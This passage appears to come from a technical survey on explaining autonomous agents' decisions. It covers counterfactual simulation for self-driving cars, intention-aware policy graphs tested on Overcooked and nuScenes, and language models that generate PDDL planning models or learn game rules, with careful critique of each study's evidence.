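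Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated scenarios: the lane change, a right turn at a crossroads, the entrance to a roundabout, and a turn into a line of waiting traffic. In each, the car saves time by inferring what another driver is about to do. The main causes CEMA identified agreed with explanations from experts who had designed IGP2, some of whom also worked on CEMA. These experts knew how the planner worked, but the test would have been more demanding if other people had judged the answers.

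The researchers then added two lanes and more traffic to the lane-change scenario, for a total of 20 vehicles. This gave CEMA 180 features to consider, each a simple fact such as whether a particular vehicle is slower than the car. CEMA still ranked the same causes highest. But the researchers had placed the extra vehicles so that the car would behave as before, which made nearly all of them irrelevant. The test therefore shows that CEMA can ignore irrelevant vehicles, but not that it can explain a decision that depends on ten vehicles at once.

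In another test, they deliberately blurred the predictions about other drivers, using the formula

φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

where θᵢ is the original probability of behaviour i, φᵢ is the new one, d is the number of possible behaviours, and α sets the amount of blurring. For three routes with invented probabilities, the effect is:

| Blurring | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 90% | 9% | 1% |
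| CEMA's usual setting (α = 0.1) | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| The most tested (α = 31.62) | 34% | 33% | 33% |

CEMA blurs the predictions slightly because otherwise some behaviours might never appear in 100 futures. The weights of the mechanical causes hardly changed across 21 settings, which ranged from no blurring to almost equal probabilities. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that CEMA is robust to inaccurate predictions.

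This is true of only one kind of inaccuracy. Blurring changes how often vehicle 1 slows down, but not how the car responds when it does. Suppose vehicle 1 slowed down in 50 of the invented futures instead of 65. The car would still change lanes in 85% of those futures and 14% of the others, so the slowing would look just as important. The average time saved would fall from 1.25 seconds to about 0.76, but the blurring test would not show this drop because the researchers applied it only to mechanical causes.

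Blurring also can't add what the simulator lacks, because d counts only the behaviours already on its list. Suppose vehicle 1 brakes for a dog, and the simulator has no dogs. Without the dog, braking makes little sense for a driver going straight on, so IGP2 infers that vehicle 1 is turning right, and CEMA includes this in its explanation to the passenger. That explanation is faithful but false, as when a hospital robot mistakes a balloon for a person. More blurring would produce more futures in which vehicle 1 goes straight on, but none in which it brakes for a dog.

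### Do people trust the car more?

Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's explanations with ones people wrote in a survey of 54 participants, apparently the same survey that supplied the texts for the study of purposes in the first section. For each of the four scenarios, they chose 25 of the best human explanations and added five from CEMA.

Another 200 people then watched two scenarios each and rated ten explanations of each on a five-point scale. About half saw CEMA's explanations in bold and were told that the car had generated them. The published coefficients imply these average ratings for people who had never used a self-driving system:

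| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Nothing in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Gyevnar and colleagues write that CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were not in bold, but these figures show no advantage in that case. Overall, CEMA and the human writers did not differ significantly (p = 0.21). Matching good human explanations is still a respectable result for a program that fills in sentence templates.

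The survey also measured trust with nine statements about self-driving cars in general, such as "I feel safe relying on a self-driving car." Half the participants answered before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered afterwards. Trust averaged 2.85 out of 5 in the first group and 2.96 in the second (p = 0.03).

Even this small effect is uncertain. The analysis treated each person's nine answers as independent, although someone who finds these cars reliable will probably also feel safe in them. Accounting for this correlation could easily make the difference non-significant. One of the nine statements was "I am wary of self-driving cars", and the analysis apparently counted agreement with it as trust. Reversing that item's score would raise the difference only to about 0.12.

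The survey also can't show that CEMA caused the increase, because everyone saw a mixture of CEMA's explanations and human ones. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly did trust self-driving cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars. Several participants said they would prefer the car to drive more cautiously. An explanation that an early turn saves time may not reassure someone who thinks the car should have waited.

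### What somebody still has to supply

CEMA removes the need to write down causes. Nobody told it that a slow vehicle ahead leads to a lane change. But it still depends on four things that people supplied for these tests:

| What CEMA needs | What it had | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A forward model | IGP2, with a road map and a list of manoeuvres | It has no alternatives to compare |
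| Separate reward terms | Travel time, acceleration, collisions and reaching the goal | It can say only that one action scored better |
| Possible goals for other drivers | Road ends, exits and stopping places | It attributes the wrong goal or none |
| Features that people understand | "Slower than us", "turns right" | It explains the decision with coordinates and speeds |

The list of manoeuvres closely resembles the hand-written action models of earlier sections. Each manoeuvre has conditions for when it can start and end. Changing to the left lane, for example, requires a lane on the left that goes in the same direction, and ends when the car is in that lane and facing the right way.

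Choosing the possible goals takes similar care. In the merging scenario, another driver stops to leave a gap for the car. Wanting to reach an exit doesn't explain this stop, so Albrecht and colleagues had IGP2 add a "stopping goal" once the vehicle comes to a standstill. IGP2 interprets this goal as a wish to let the car in. Without it, CEMA would have had no futures in which a driver stopped to be helpful.

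Many learned agents don't provide the separate reward terms that the explainer needs. If a neural network gives each action a single score, the explainer can't tell how much of that score comes from speed and how much from safety. It could tell the passenger that changing lanes was better, but not whether it was better for speed or for safety.

### A language model questions the simulator

A simulator doesn't have to generate alternatives at random. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, present a successor to CEMA called AXIS, in which a language model chooses what to simulate. AXIS needs a simulator that lets it override what a vehicle does, but it doesn't need the probability of each future. The language model can use four commands:

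| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add | Puts in a vehicle with a given starting point and goal |
| Remove | Takes a vehicle out |
| What if | Makes a vehicle carry out certain manoeuvres from a given time |
| What | Reports what a vehicle is doing at a given time |

In each round, the language model chooses a command, the simulator runs it, AXIS converts the results into text, and the language model drafts an explanation. The language model can run up to ten rounds, or stop earlier if it has enough information. On average, it used about five.

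In the lane-change scenario, one language model made the car stay in its lane, and the car had to slow down significantly. The model then kept vehicle 1 from merging, and the car drove on smoothly without changing lanes. Each test deliberately changes one thing, so AXIS is less likely than CEMA to confuse the effect of the lane change with the effect of slow traffic.

However, the purpose given in the explanation is the language model's own interpretation. In Llama 3.3's explanation, the car had probably changed lanes to avoid a conflict or make space. Those are common reasons for changing lanes, but CEMA had compared rewards for the same manoeuvre and ranked travel time first.

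Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on 22 questions about ten driving scenarios, with up to five vehicles in each. In two scenarios another driver behaves irrationally, and in three a vehicle is hidden from view. Another language model, a version of Claude 3.5, scored the explanations' correctness from 1 to 5 against descriptions written by the researchers. It also used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing from four options for each.

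| Language model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next manoeuvre predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal predictions improved for four. With no explanation, Claude predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the manoeuvres. Explanations written without the simulator therefore did little to help prediction, and Llama's seem to have been misleading about the next manoeuvre.

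These differences are less impressive than they look. The rise from 59% to 73% is only three more correct answers out of 22. More seriously, the scores for AXIS come from its best round, which the researchers picked using Claude's marks for correctness and preference, while the language models without AXIS had only one attempt. A passenger couldn't pick the best round this way, because they wouldn't have the researchers' description of the right answer.

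Gyevnár and colleagues also publish averages over all rounds for each scenario. Weighted by the number of questions, these still show gains in correctness of about 0.2 to 0.7 points for three of the models, but Llama's correctness rises by only 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1's falls by 0.07. Averaging over all rounds is a harsh measure because it includes early drafts based on little information, but the results suggest that picking the best round accounts for much of the improvement.

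Satisfaction scores for the explanations rose from 2.69 to 3.49 for DeepSeek-V3 but fell from 2.86 to 2.50 for GPT-4.1. Claude often marked explanations down for lacking exact times and distances, which most passengers wouldn't want. Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with people, and until then it's unclear whether AXIS helps anyone understand a car's behavior.

The "add" command could in principle help with things missing from the record, since the language model can add a vehicle that nobody saw and check whether it would explain what happened. But most of the language models concentrated on removing vehicles and changing their manoeuvres. In one scenario, a driver stops because the road is blocked by another vehicle, which a building hides from the self-driving car. Average correctness over all rounds in this scenario stayed below 3 for every language model. The command also can't add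 something, such as a dog, that nobody has built into the simulator.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Some newer simulators learn to generate video from recordings of real driving, so nobody has to list the possible objects and manoeuvres. Their developers often say these simulators can show what would have happened if a car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this confuses two questions.

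Suppose a car approaches a junction and another vehicle comes out of a side street. To show what would have happened if the car had accelerated, the simulator should still include that vehicle. But it usually receives only the new action and the footage from before the vehicle appeared, so it generates a plausible future that may not include the vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues measured this in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, where they could find the right answer by replaying the same events with a different action. They scored two learned simulators on 186 cases, with 0 for a video that omits the event and 1 for one that reproduces it. The overall scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the simulator and the method of comparing images. When the researchers also supplied the later footage, adjusted to the car's new position, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The videos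 covered only about a second after the change, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts instead of reacting to it.

CEMA has a similar limitation, because it also starts from an earlier moment and samples new behaviour for the other drivers. This is reasonable for finding out what a decision depended on, but less suitable for a passenger who wants to know how this particular trip would have gone if the car had acted differently. Likewise, if a nurse asks what would have happened had the hospital robot taken the lift, the simulation should keep the actual queue instead of generating a new one.

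Using the real events may also make simulation easier. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) trained agents with simulators that use what happened as a reference and predict only what a different action would change. When the surroundings were harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions, these simulators were easier to train than ordinary ones and led to better decisions.

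A learned simulator can also run backwards. The explainer in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) starts from the action a user expected and generates an earlier situation in which the agent would have chosen it. In a user study, this significantly improved people's ability to identify what in the environment had made the agent fail. For the hospital robot, such an explainer might show the nurse the lift without a queue. It could show her an unlocked door only if its training recordings had included one.

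## Can the model be built by watching the agent?

An explainer such as CEMA still needs somebody to build a simulator and list the agent's rewards. An outsider often has neither the simulator nor the list. A hospital that buys a delivery robot, for example, can watch what the robot does but may not be able to see its program.

A policy graph can be built from these recordings alone. It is a graph of states and actions whose probabilities come from counting what the agent did. The graph estimates the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The idea goes back at least to 2017, when Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah used it to explain robot controllers.

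### Counting what the agent does

Someone first chooses a few facts to describe each recorded moment. For example, a robot's log may contain coordinates and battery voltages, but the graph might include only which room the robot is in and whether its battery is low. Moments described by the same facts count as the same state.

A program counts how often the robot took each action in each recorded state. If the robot was in the hall 1,000 times and set off for its dock 700 of those times, the program estimates the probability of that choice as 0.7. The program also counts which state followed each action. This second set of counts is an environment model, built without anyone writing down preconditions or effects. Readers can check any number against the recorded moments it came from.

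Early policy graphs were used to answer "why?" by listing facts, for instance that a robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part. This explains when the robot moves north, but not for what purpose. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, added purposes. A person proposes a "desire", made up of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it in those states. For a cleaning robot, the states might be those in which it is beside its dock with a low battery, and the action would be docking.

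The program then calculates the agent's "intention", which is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire. In a belief-desire-intention agent, an intention is something a programmer can look up in the running program. Here it is a forecast based on past behaviour. For a desire d with action a_d, the intention in state s is

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, except paths on which the agent has already fulfilled it. P(path) is the product of the probabilities of each action and each resulting state on the path.

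### How likely is the robot to dock?

Suppose a robot in the hall goes to its dock with probability 0.7 and to the kitchen with probability 0.3. When it reaches the dock, it docks with probability 0.9, and otherwise the episode ends. When it reaches the kitchen, it returns to the hall with probability 0.5, and otherwise the episode ends.

The direct path contributes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The robot could also visit the kitchen once, return and then dock, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 0.09. Each further trip to the kitchen contributes 0.15 times as much as the one before, so the total is

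0.63 / (1 − 0.15) = 0.63 / 0.85 ≈ 0.74

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' program calculates this figure by working backwards. It starts with 0.9 at the dock, passes 0.63 back to the hall, passes half of that to the kitchen, and continues until the amounts are too small to matter. The intention to dock from the kitchen is half the hall's final value, or 0.37.

These values let the program answer three kinds of question. If a listener asks what the robot intends to do, the program lists the desires with high values. If the listener asks why the robot is heading for the dock, the program answers that this raises the robot's intention to dock from 0.74 to 0.90. Going to the kitchen lowers the intention to 0.37, so the desire to dock can't explain that trip. The program treats the trip as unintentional unless somebody has proposed another desire that explains it, such as fetching a cup. If the listener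 asks how the robot will dock, the program gives a sequence of actions and the expected changes from each.

Some actions, such as buying a lottery ticket to get rich, usually don't bring the agent closer to its goal but occasionally do. For these, the program gives the probability of an improvement and its likely size.

### When does a probability count as an intention?

A robot with a 5% chance of docking hardly intends to dock. The listener therefore sets a commitment threshold, C, and the program ignores any intention below it. A low threshold lets the program explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the purposes it cites will go unfulfilled.

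For example, if every episode starts in the hall, the docking robot is in the hall for 50% of the recorded moments, at the dock for 35% and in the kitchen for 15%.

| Threshold | Where the robot "intends" to dock | Share of moments explained | Average chance that it will dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Hall, dock and kitchen | 100% | 74% |
| 0.5 | Hall and dock | 85% | 81% |
| 0.8 | Dock only | 35% | 90% |

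Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the third column to measure how interpretable the behaviour is and the last to measure how reliable the explanations are. But both columns come from the graph itself, so the last one is a prediction of reliability rather than a test on new recordings.

The prediction also assumes that only the current state matters. Suppose the robot always heads for the dock once it has been to the kitchen. Its true chance of docking from the kitchen would then be 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, but the graph would still give 0.37 because it treats first and later visits to the hall alike. Adding the fact "has been to the kitchen" to the state would fix this, but someone would have to think of including it.

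### Two cooks and one pot

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make onion soup together. The agents have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it, and they score points only for the delivery. One of the two kitchens was so cramped that the agents got in each other's way. In the other, a counter separated them, and one agent had to pass ingredients across it.

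Most of the agents had learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The researchers stopped the training early, so the agents still behaved oddly at times.

| Pair of agents | Average score, cramped kitchen | Average score, divided kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents that learned together | 388 | 395 |
| An agent trained to work with an imitation of human players, and that imitation | 251 | 108 |
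| An agent that acts at random, and one from the first pair | 22 | 8 |

The researchers built the graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. They described each moment by what the agents were holding, the state of each pot, the next step towards each useful item and the partner's direction. They then proposed three kinds of desire: to start cooking in an empty pot, to add an onion to a pot already in use, and to serve soup.

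In the cramped kitchen, the graphs showed that the first pair of agents had divided the work completely, with one cooking and the other serving. The second pair mostly did the same. Nobody had told the agents to specialise, so a reader of their reward rules would not have known that they did.

In one example state, the agent trained to work with the human imitation is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its partner is to the southwest. It seems obvious that the agent will serve the soup, but its intention to do so is only 0.505. The program reports this intention with a threshold of 0.5, but would report no purpose if the threshold were 0.51.

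When asked why the agent would use the pot, the program answers that this furthers serving, because it raises the intention to serve by 0.08. When asked how the agent will serve, it lists the four steps of the most favourable path: take the soup, go right, go down and hand it over. A second version of the algorithm samples paths at random, so the listener also sees how the plan could fail.

The researchers could tell from the low intention value, 0.505, that something was wrong, but they had to examine the graph further to find out what. The partner was close to the dishes and often took one. It was then stuck with a dish it couldn't use and stopped cooking. About half the time, the first agent gave up on serving and left it to the partner.

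The divided kitchen shows that the results depend heavily on which desires are proposed. The agents on the left couldn't reach a pot or the serving area, so their intentions were zero throughout, and the researchers left them out of the chart as "intentionless". But the pair that learned together scored 395, which was possible only because the agent on the left kept passing ingredients. A value of zero for every desire may therefore mean only that nobody has proposed the right one. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, an earlier and longer account of the method, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) suggest adding desires such as placing an onion on the counter.

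They also suggest a way to find such gaps. The program plots the agent's intentions over time, and a person looks for long stretches without any, or for strong intentions that the agent never fulfils. In one run, the agent on the right had no intention for about 80 steps. Both pots were full of soup, but its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of the dish the agent needed. Here the list of desires was adequate, and the agent had nothing useful to do.

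### Watching a real car

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from a self-driving car in city traffic. It uses 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with two frames a second. It describes each frame with eleven facts, including the car's speed, its position in the lane, and whether a crosswalk, stop sign or pedestrian was in front of it.

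The scenes were too short to show where the car was going, so the researchers proposed short-term desires. Some were safe, such as keeping to the lane or braking for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Others were unsafe, such as ignoring a stop sign. With a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

| Desire | Share of the time the car had this intention | Chance that it would fulfil it |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
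| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Braking for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Lane keeping accounts for most of the first row, which makes the result less impressive than it looks. The car fulfils that desire whenever it drives along its lane, whether it accelerates, brakes or carries on. The explanation "It wanted to keep to its lane" is correct most of the time, but few passengers would need it.

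The figure in the last row doesn't show that the car drove dangerously. The car fulfils the desire to ignore a stop sign if, in any single frame, it moves near one without braking, so a car that rolls on for half a second and then stops correctly counts as having both ignored and obeyed the sign. The figure is a reason to look at the recordings, which is how Montese and colleagues propose to use such results.

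Gaps in the map caused other problems. The nuScenes map doesn't record the colour of traffic lights, so the researchers treated every light as red. The car didn't slow down or stop in 16.4% of the cases in which it supposedly intended to, probably because most of those lights were green. In another scene, the map lacked part of a lane divider, so the graph showed the intention to change lanes only after the car had begun changing lanes.

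In the most telling case, another vehicle cut in and the car braked almost to a halt. Montese later used this scene to show how hard it is to guess a listener's foil. Just before this, the car's intention to keep its lane was 0.993. While it was braking, its strongest intention was to move to the right, at 0.589. The program's explanation for the braking was that it furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008.

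Passengers would be unlikely to accept this explanation. The car was presumably avoiding a collision, as the researchers suggest, but their list of desires didn't include avoiding collisions. The program selected the best explanation available from that list, though the tiny increase suggested that the real reason was missing. An explainer could require a minimum increase and, if no desire meets it, report that none of the known desires explains the action.

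### What nobody has recorded

A policy graph can't be used to answer questions about actions the agent never took during recording. In the Overcooked state described above, the agent had only used the pot, gone up or gone down. If someone asks "why didn't you go left?", the graph has no record of what would have followed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest answering contrastive questions by asking "why?" about both actions and comparing the answers, but this works only if the agent has taken both.

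The agent may also reach a state that isn't in the graph. Later in the run with the missing dish, the agent stood by the serving area holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. Instead of serving, it alternated between reaching for the onion and turning away. The researchers guess that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never encountered an onion there while carrying soup. The graph couldn't explain this behavior because the situation had never occurred in 1,500 episodes.

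More recordings help, but each added fact multiplies the number of possible states. The eleven facts about the car allow 122,880 combinations, while 830 scenes of 40 frames each contain only about 33,000 frames. Many combinations never occur on real roads, but others are just rare. If a state appears only once in the recordings, the graph assigns a probability of 100% to whatever the car did next.

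At night, for example, the car never showed an intention to obey or ignore a stop sign. Montese and colleagues couldn't tell whether the car had failed to see the signs, people had labelled them wrongly, or there were no stop signs on the night routes.

An explainer with access to the agent's surroundings could fill some gaps in the model by having the agent try actions it rarely takes, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose as future work. This would make "why not?" questions easier to answer, but it requires experimenting on the agent as well as watching it, which is easier in a cooking game than in traffic.

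### The choice of facts changes the answer

The 2024 account includes what appears to be the same Overcooked state, with the dish in hand and the soup ready, but without any facts about the partner. The intention to serve is then 0.82 instead of 0.505. Both numbers are correct, because 0.82 is an average over everything the partner might be doing, while 0.505 applies when the partner is to the southwest. In that case, a listener who heard only 0.82 would be much too confident that the soup would be served.

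One way to check whether the facts are adequate is to build "surrogate" agents that choose their actions using the graph's probabilities, then compare them with the original agent. *Policy graphs in action*, a demonstration of the method, does this and treats a close match as support for the explanations.

This check can expose serious omissions. In the divided kitchen, the agent trained with the human imitation scored 108 on average. The published score differences imply that its surrogate scored zero when the graph left out the partner's position, and about the same as the original agent when the graph included it. Yet the measures of interpretability and reliability hardly differed between the two graphs, so they can look good even when the graph fails to capture how the agent succeeds.

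Predictability is also an unreliable guide. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues imagine an agent that should go up only when a light is green. On red it picks another direction at random, and on yellow it always goes left. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. A graph that distinguishes only "red" from "not red" makes the agent look more predictable than one that distinguishes "green" from "not green". But it also merges green with yellow, which almost hides the one decision that matters, going up on green. The agent appears to go up in only 9% of the moments when the light isn't red (5 out of 55).

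A program can choose the groups instead. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes graphs that group states in which the agent behaves similarly. This saves work, but the groups may not match anything a listener would recognise. A person would then have to interpret the groups before using them to explain the agent.

### A strong aim or an easy situation?

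Even the agent that acted at random in Overcooked sometimes had a high intention to serve soup, because in a few states random moves were likely to lead to a delivery eventually. These states made up less than 0.1% of the total in the cramped kitchen, so they hardly affected the results, but they show that an agent can have a high intention without aiming at anything.

Montese (2026) explains that this happens because the formula multiplies the probability that the agent chooses an action by the probability that the action works, so it mixes how much the agent favours an outcome with how feasible the outcome is. She proposes also calculating a "potential intention", the highest intention the agent could reach if it could choose every action until it fulfilled the desire. Comparing the agent's actual intention with this maximum shows whether the agent is doing as well as it could. This work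 is still in progress.

Suppose the docking robot chooses where to go from the hall but doesn't control the other probabilities. Its potential intention is 0.90, which it would reach if it always went straight to the dock. Its actual intention is lower, at 0.74. A second robot always goes straight to its dock, but the dock works only one time in five. This robot's intention is 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. But its potential intention is also 0.20, so the robot couldn't have done more to dock.

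Comparing intention with potential intention doesn't show when all of an agent's options are equally good. If a third robot is in a hall where every door leads to the dock, its intention and potential intention are both 0.90, whichever door it picks and for whatever reason. To see that the robot has no real choice, an explainer also needs to know how badly it could have done.

An earlier method includes this. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the agent's probability of reaching an outcome, P, with the highest and lowest that any policy could achieve:

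intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

A quotient near 1 means the agent acted almost as if it were trying to bring about the outcome. The scope measures how much the agent's choices mattered. If the scope is small, the method yields no conclusion.

| Robot | Intention | Best possible | Worst possible | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes visits the kitchen | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
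| Always heads for an unreliable dock | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Every door leads to the dock | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Undefined | 0 |

In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' main example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck blocks its view. The quotient was 0.73, which suggests the car did little to avoid the collision. But the scope was only 0.18, because by then even the best driving would have made little difference. The evidence was therefore too weak to support a conclusion either way.

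It then generated similar scenarios, for example with less ice or without the truck. With 20 of these added, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached the required 0.5, which met the method's criteria for evidence of intentional behaviour. "Intentional" is a strong word for this result, because a car that couldn't detect pedestrians might behave in much the same way. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no information about what the agent believes, so they claim only incomplete evidence.

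The method also needs a correct model of everything relevant in the environment, a requirement that policy graphs were meant to avoid. For one car, one pedestrian and one crosswalk, that model had about 120,000 states. A policy graph could instead provide estimates of the best and worst outcomes, but only from actions that someone has seen the agent take. If the docking robot has never used the back door, the graph can't show whether that would have been a better way to the dock.

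## Can language models write or repair the model?

If recordings of a robot never show it using the back door, they can't show where that door leads. A language model might supply a guess, because its training text describes many other buildings. It might also reduce the work of writing an environment model by hand. Researchers have tried to automate three tasks: translating existing documents into a planning model, working out rules from an agent's experience, and adding missing facts while a robot is at work.

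### Translating engineering files

Factories often have detailed digital descriptions of their machines. Two recent methods convert such descriptions into PDDL, the standard planning language, without using a language model.

One method starts from diagrams in SysML, a notation for describing technical systems. An engineer labels parts of the diagrams as object types, conditions or actions, and templates turn the labels into PDDL. In *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning*, Nabizada, Beers and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a robot arm that screws collars onto rivets inside an aircraft fuselage. The resulting model had 12 actions, and VAL, a standard checking program, found no errors.

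The model can still be wrong. As printed, the action for moving to the next rivet requires power and a finished collar on the rivet the arm is leaving, but it doesn't require the arm to be at that rivet. Suppose rivet B is 3 centimetres to the left of rivet A, and C is 3 to the right. If the arm works on A, then B, then C, it travels 3 + 6 = 9 centimetres. But the planner can treat the second move as starting from A, which gives 3 + 3 = 6. An explainer that used this model to compare two orders of work could therefore give the wrong difference in distance.

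The other method needs no planning labels. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (Nabizada, Wirt and colleagues, 2026) uses Asset Administration Shells, a standard format for digital descriptions of industrial equipment. With the right entries, files in this format list what each machine function requires and guarantees. A program turns the requirements into preconditions and the guarantees into effects.

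For a teaching production line with 30 conveyor segments, the program produced a model with 9 actions and 45 objects in about 0.3 seconds. The researchers then removed some conveyor shortcuts from the files and regenerated the model. The shortest plan had 35 steps with both shortcuts, 59 without the lower one, and 65 without either. An explainer could use these figures to answer "Why do we need the lower shortcut?" Without it, the plan takes 24 more steps, because idle carriers have to go the long way round to let the product through.

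It couldn't report how many minutes that would add, because the method doesn't yet convert durations. Some answers would also be slow, since the planner needed more than three and a half minutes for the layout with no shortcuts, compared with 7 seconds for the one with only the lower shortcut. People still wrote the engineering files by hand, so if someone forgot to record a connection between two conveyors, the PDDL would lack it too.

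### Writing PDDL from ordinary text

Language models are more useful when the information is in prose, such as a manual or a list of hospital rules. But the PDDL they write is often wrong even when its syntax is correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, cites results from the Planetarium benchmark in which more than 96% of the generated PDDL had correct syntax, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning.

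Results elsewhere depend heavily on the task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) compared six models on translating goals alone, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 96% right. The test also included goals that PDDL can't express, for which the right response was to write no PDDL. If a model writes some anyway, an explainer that uses it would justify a robot's actions by a goal that nobody set. Gemini 2.5 Flash made this mistake in two cases, the fewest of the six.

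Writing a whole model is harder. In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026), language models had to describe chemical reactions in PDDL so that a planner could find a way to make a given molecule. Every attempt failed when they wrote the PDDL directly from the molecules' text codes. After the researchers divided the work into stages, the planner could solve every problem with PDDL from any of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1. But as the number of reactions grew, even valid files matched ingredients to products less accurately.

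Results also depend on the language model. *PDDLCoder* (2026) has a language model write PDDL and revise it repeatedly. A Gemma model produced valid syntax in 92.5% of cases, GLM 4.7 Flash in 37.7%, and Llama 4 Scout in 6.6%. Most of these tests used small or older models, so the failure rates may not apply to the strongest current ones.

Some mistakes in meaning are easy to miss. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning via Semantic-Enriched Agentic Framework* (2026) describes a language model that creates both "tile-clear" and "tile-free" for the same fact. If one action makes a tile clear and the next requires it to be free, the planner can't use the first action to enable the second. An explainer would report that the tile isn't free, although it's empty. The framework checks for such duplicates and returns them to the language model for correction,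 up to a fixed number of rounds.

Running a planner exposes other faults. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models with Planner-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026) lists missing objects and incomplete starting facts, which can make a problem invalid or unsolvable. But a missing precondition makes planning easier. If the language model leaves out the locked door by the hospital lift, the planner will still find a plan and report no error.

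Finding that error requires something to compare the model with. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that researchers normally measure correctness against a reference model or reference traces, and that neither exists for a new domain.

### Learning the rules of a survival game

An agent can also compare a model with its own experience. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a version of Crafter, a game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model plays the game once, with instructions to discover as many rules as possible. A language model then explains each change in the record of that game by writing a small Python "law" with a precondition and an effect.

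Many of these laws are wrong, so the method, called OneLife, gives each law i a weight θᵢ. It combines the laws' predictions with the formula

p(v) ∝ Π φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

where φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i gives to outcome v. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of moving towards the player and a 20% chance of moving away, while a mistaken law gives the reverse. With equal weights they cancel out, and each direction gets 50%. OneLife adjusts the weights to fit the record, and if the mistaken law's weight falls to zero, the prediction becomes 80%.

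To test the learned rules, the researchers mixed the true next state of the game with impossible ones, for a total of 7 to 11 candidates. OneLife ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time, though this was better than the 13.0% for the same laws without learned weights and the 8.5% for random guessing. It also ranked the true state higher, on average, than an earlier weighting method did in 16 of 23 scenarios.

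The language model did better at comparing plans. Khan and colleagues wrote a good plan and a bad one for each of three tasks, and simulated both. For example, a player with low health could make a sword before fighting two zombies, or attack them immediately. The language model picked the better plan in all three tasks, though random guessing would do so one time in eight. An explainer needs this kind of comparison to answer "why didn't you attack straight away?"

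OneLife didn't have to work out what to track, because the researchers had rebuilt the game to provide its complete state as text, with more than 100 named values.

### Learning from pixels

The agent in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) starts with much less. It plays the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where it sees only coloured pixels and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

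A language model writes notes in English about possible objects and rules, including uncertain ones. It also writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action. A checker runs the whole record of the game through this program and returns any wrong predictions to the language model, which revises the program. Once the program reproduces the record, a planner can use the program to look for a way to win. If the plan fails, the failure reveals another mistake in the program.

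The system also looks for facts it has overlooked. Suppose a player tries to move right ten times, but moves only six times. The games involve no chance, so something must distinguish the six successes from the four failures, for instance a wall. The system scores its uncertainty about each situation as

1 − s / (n + 1)

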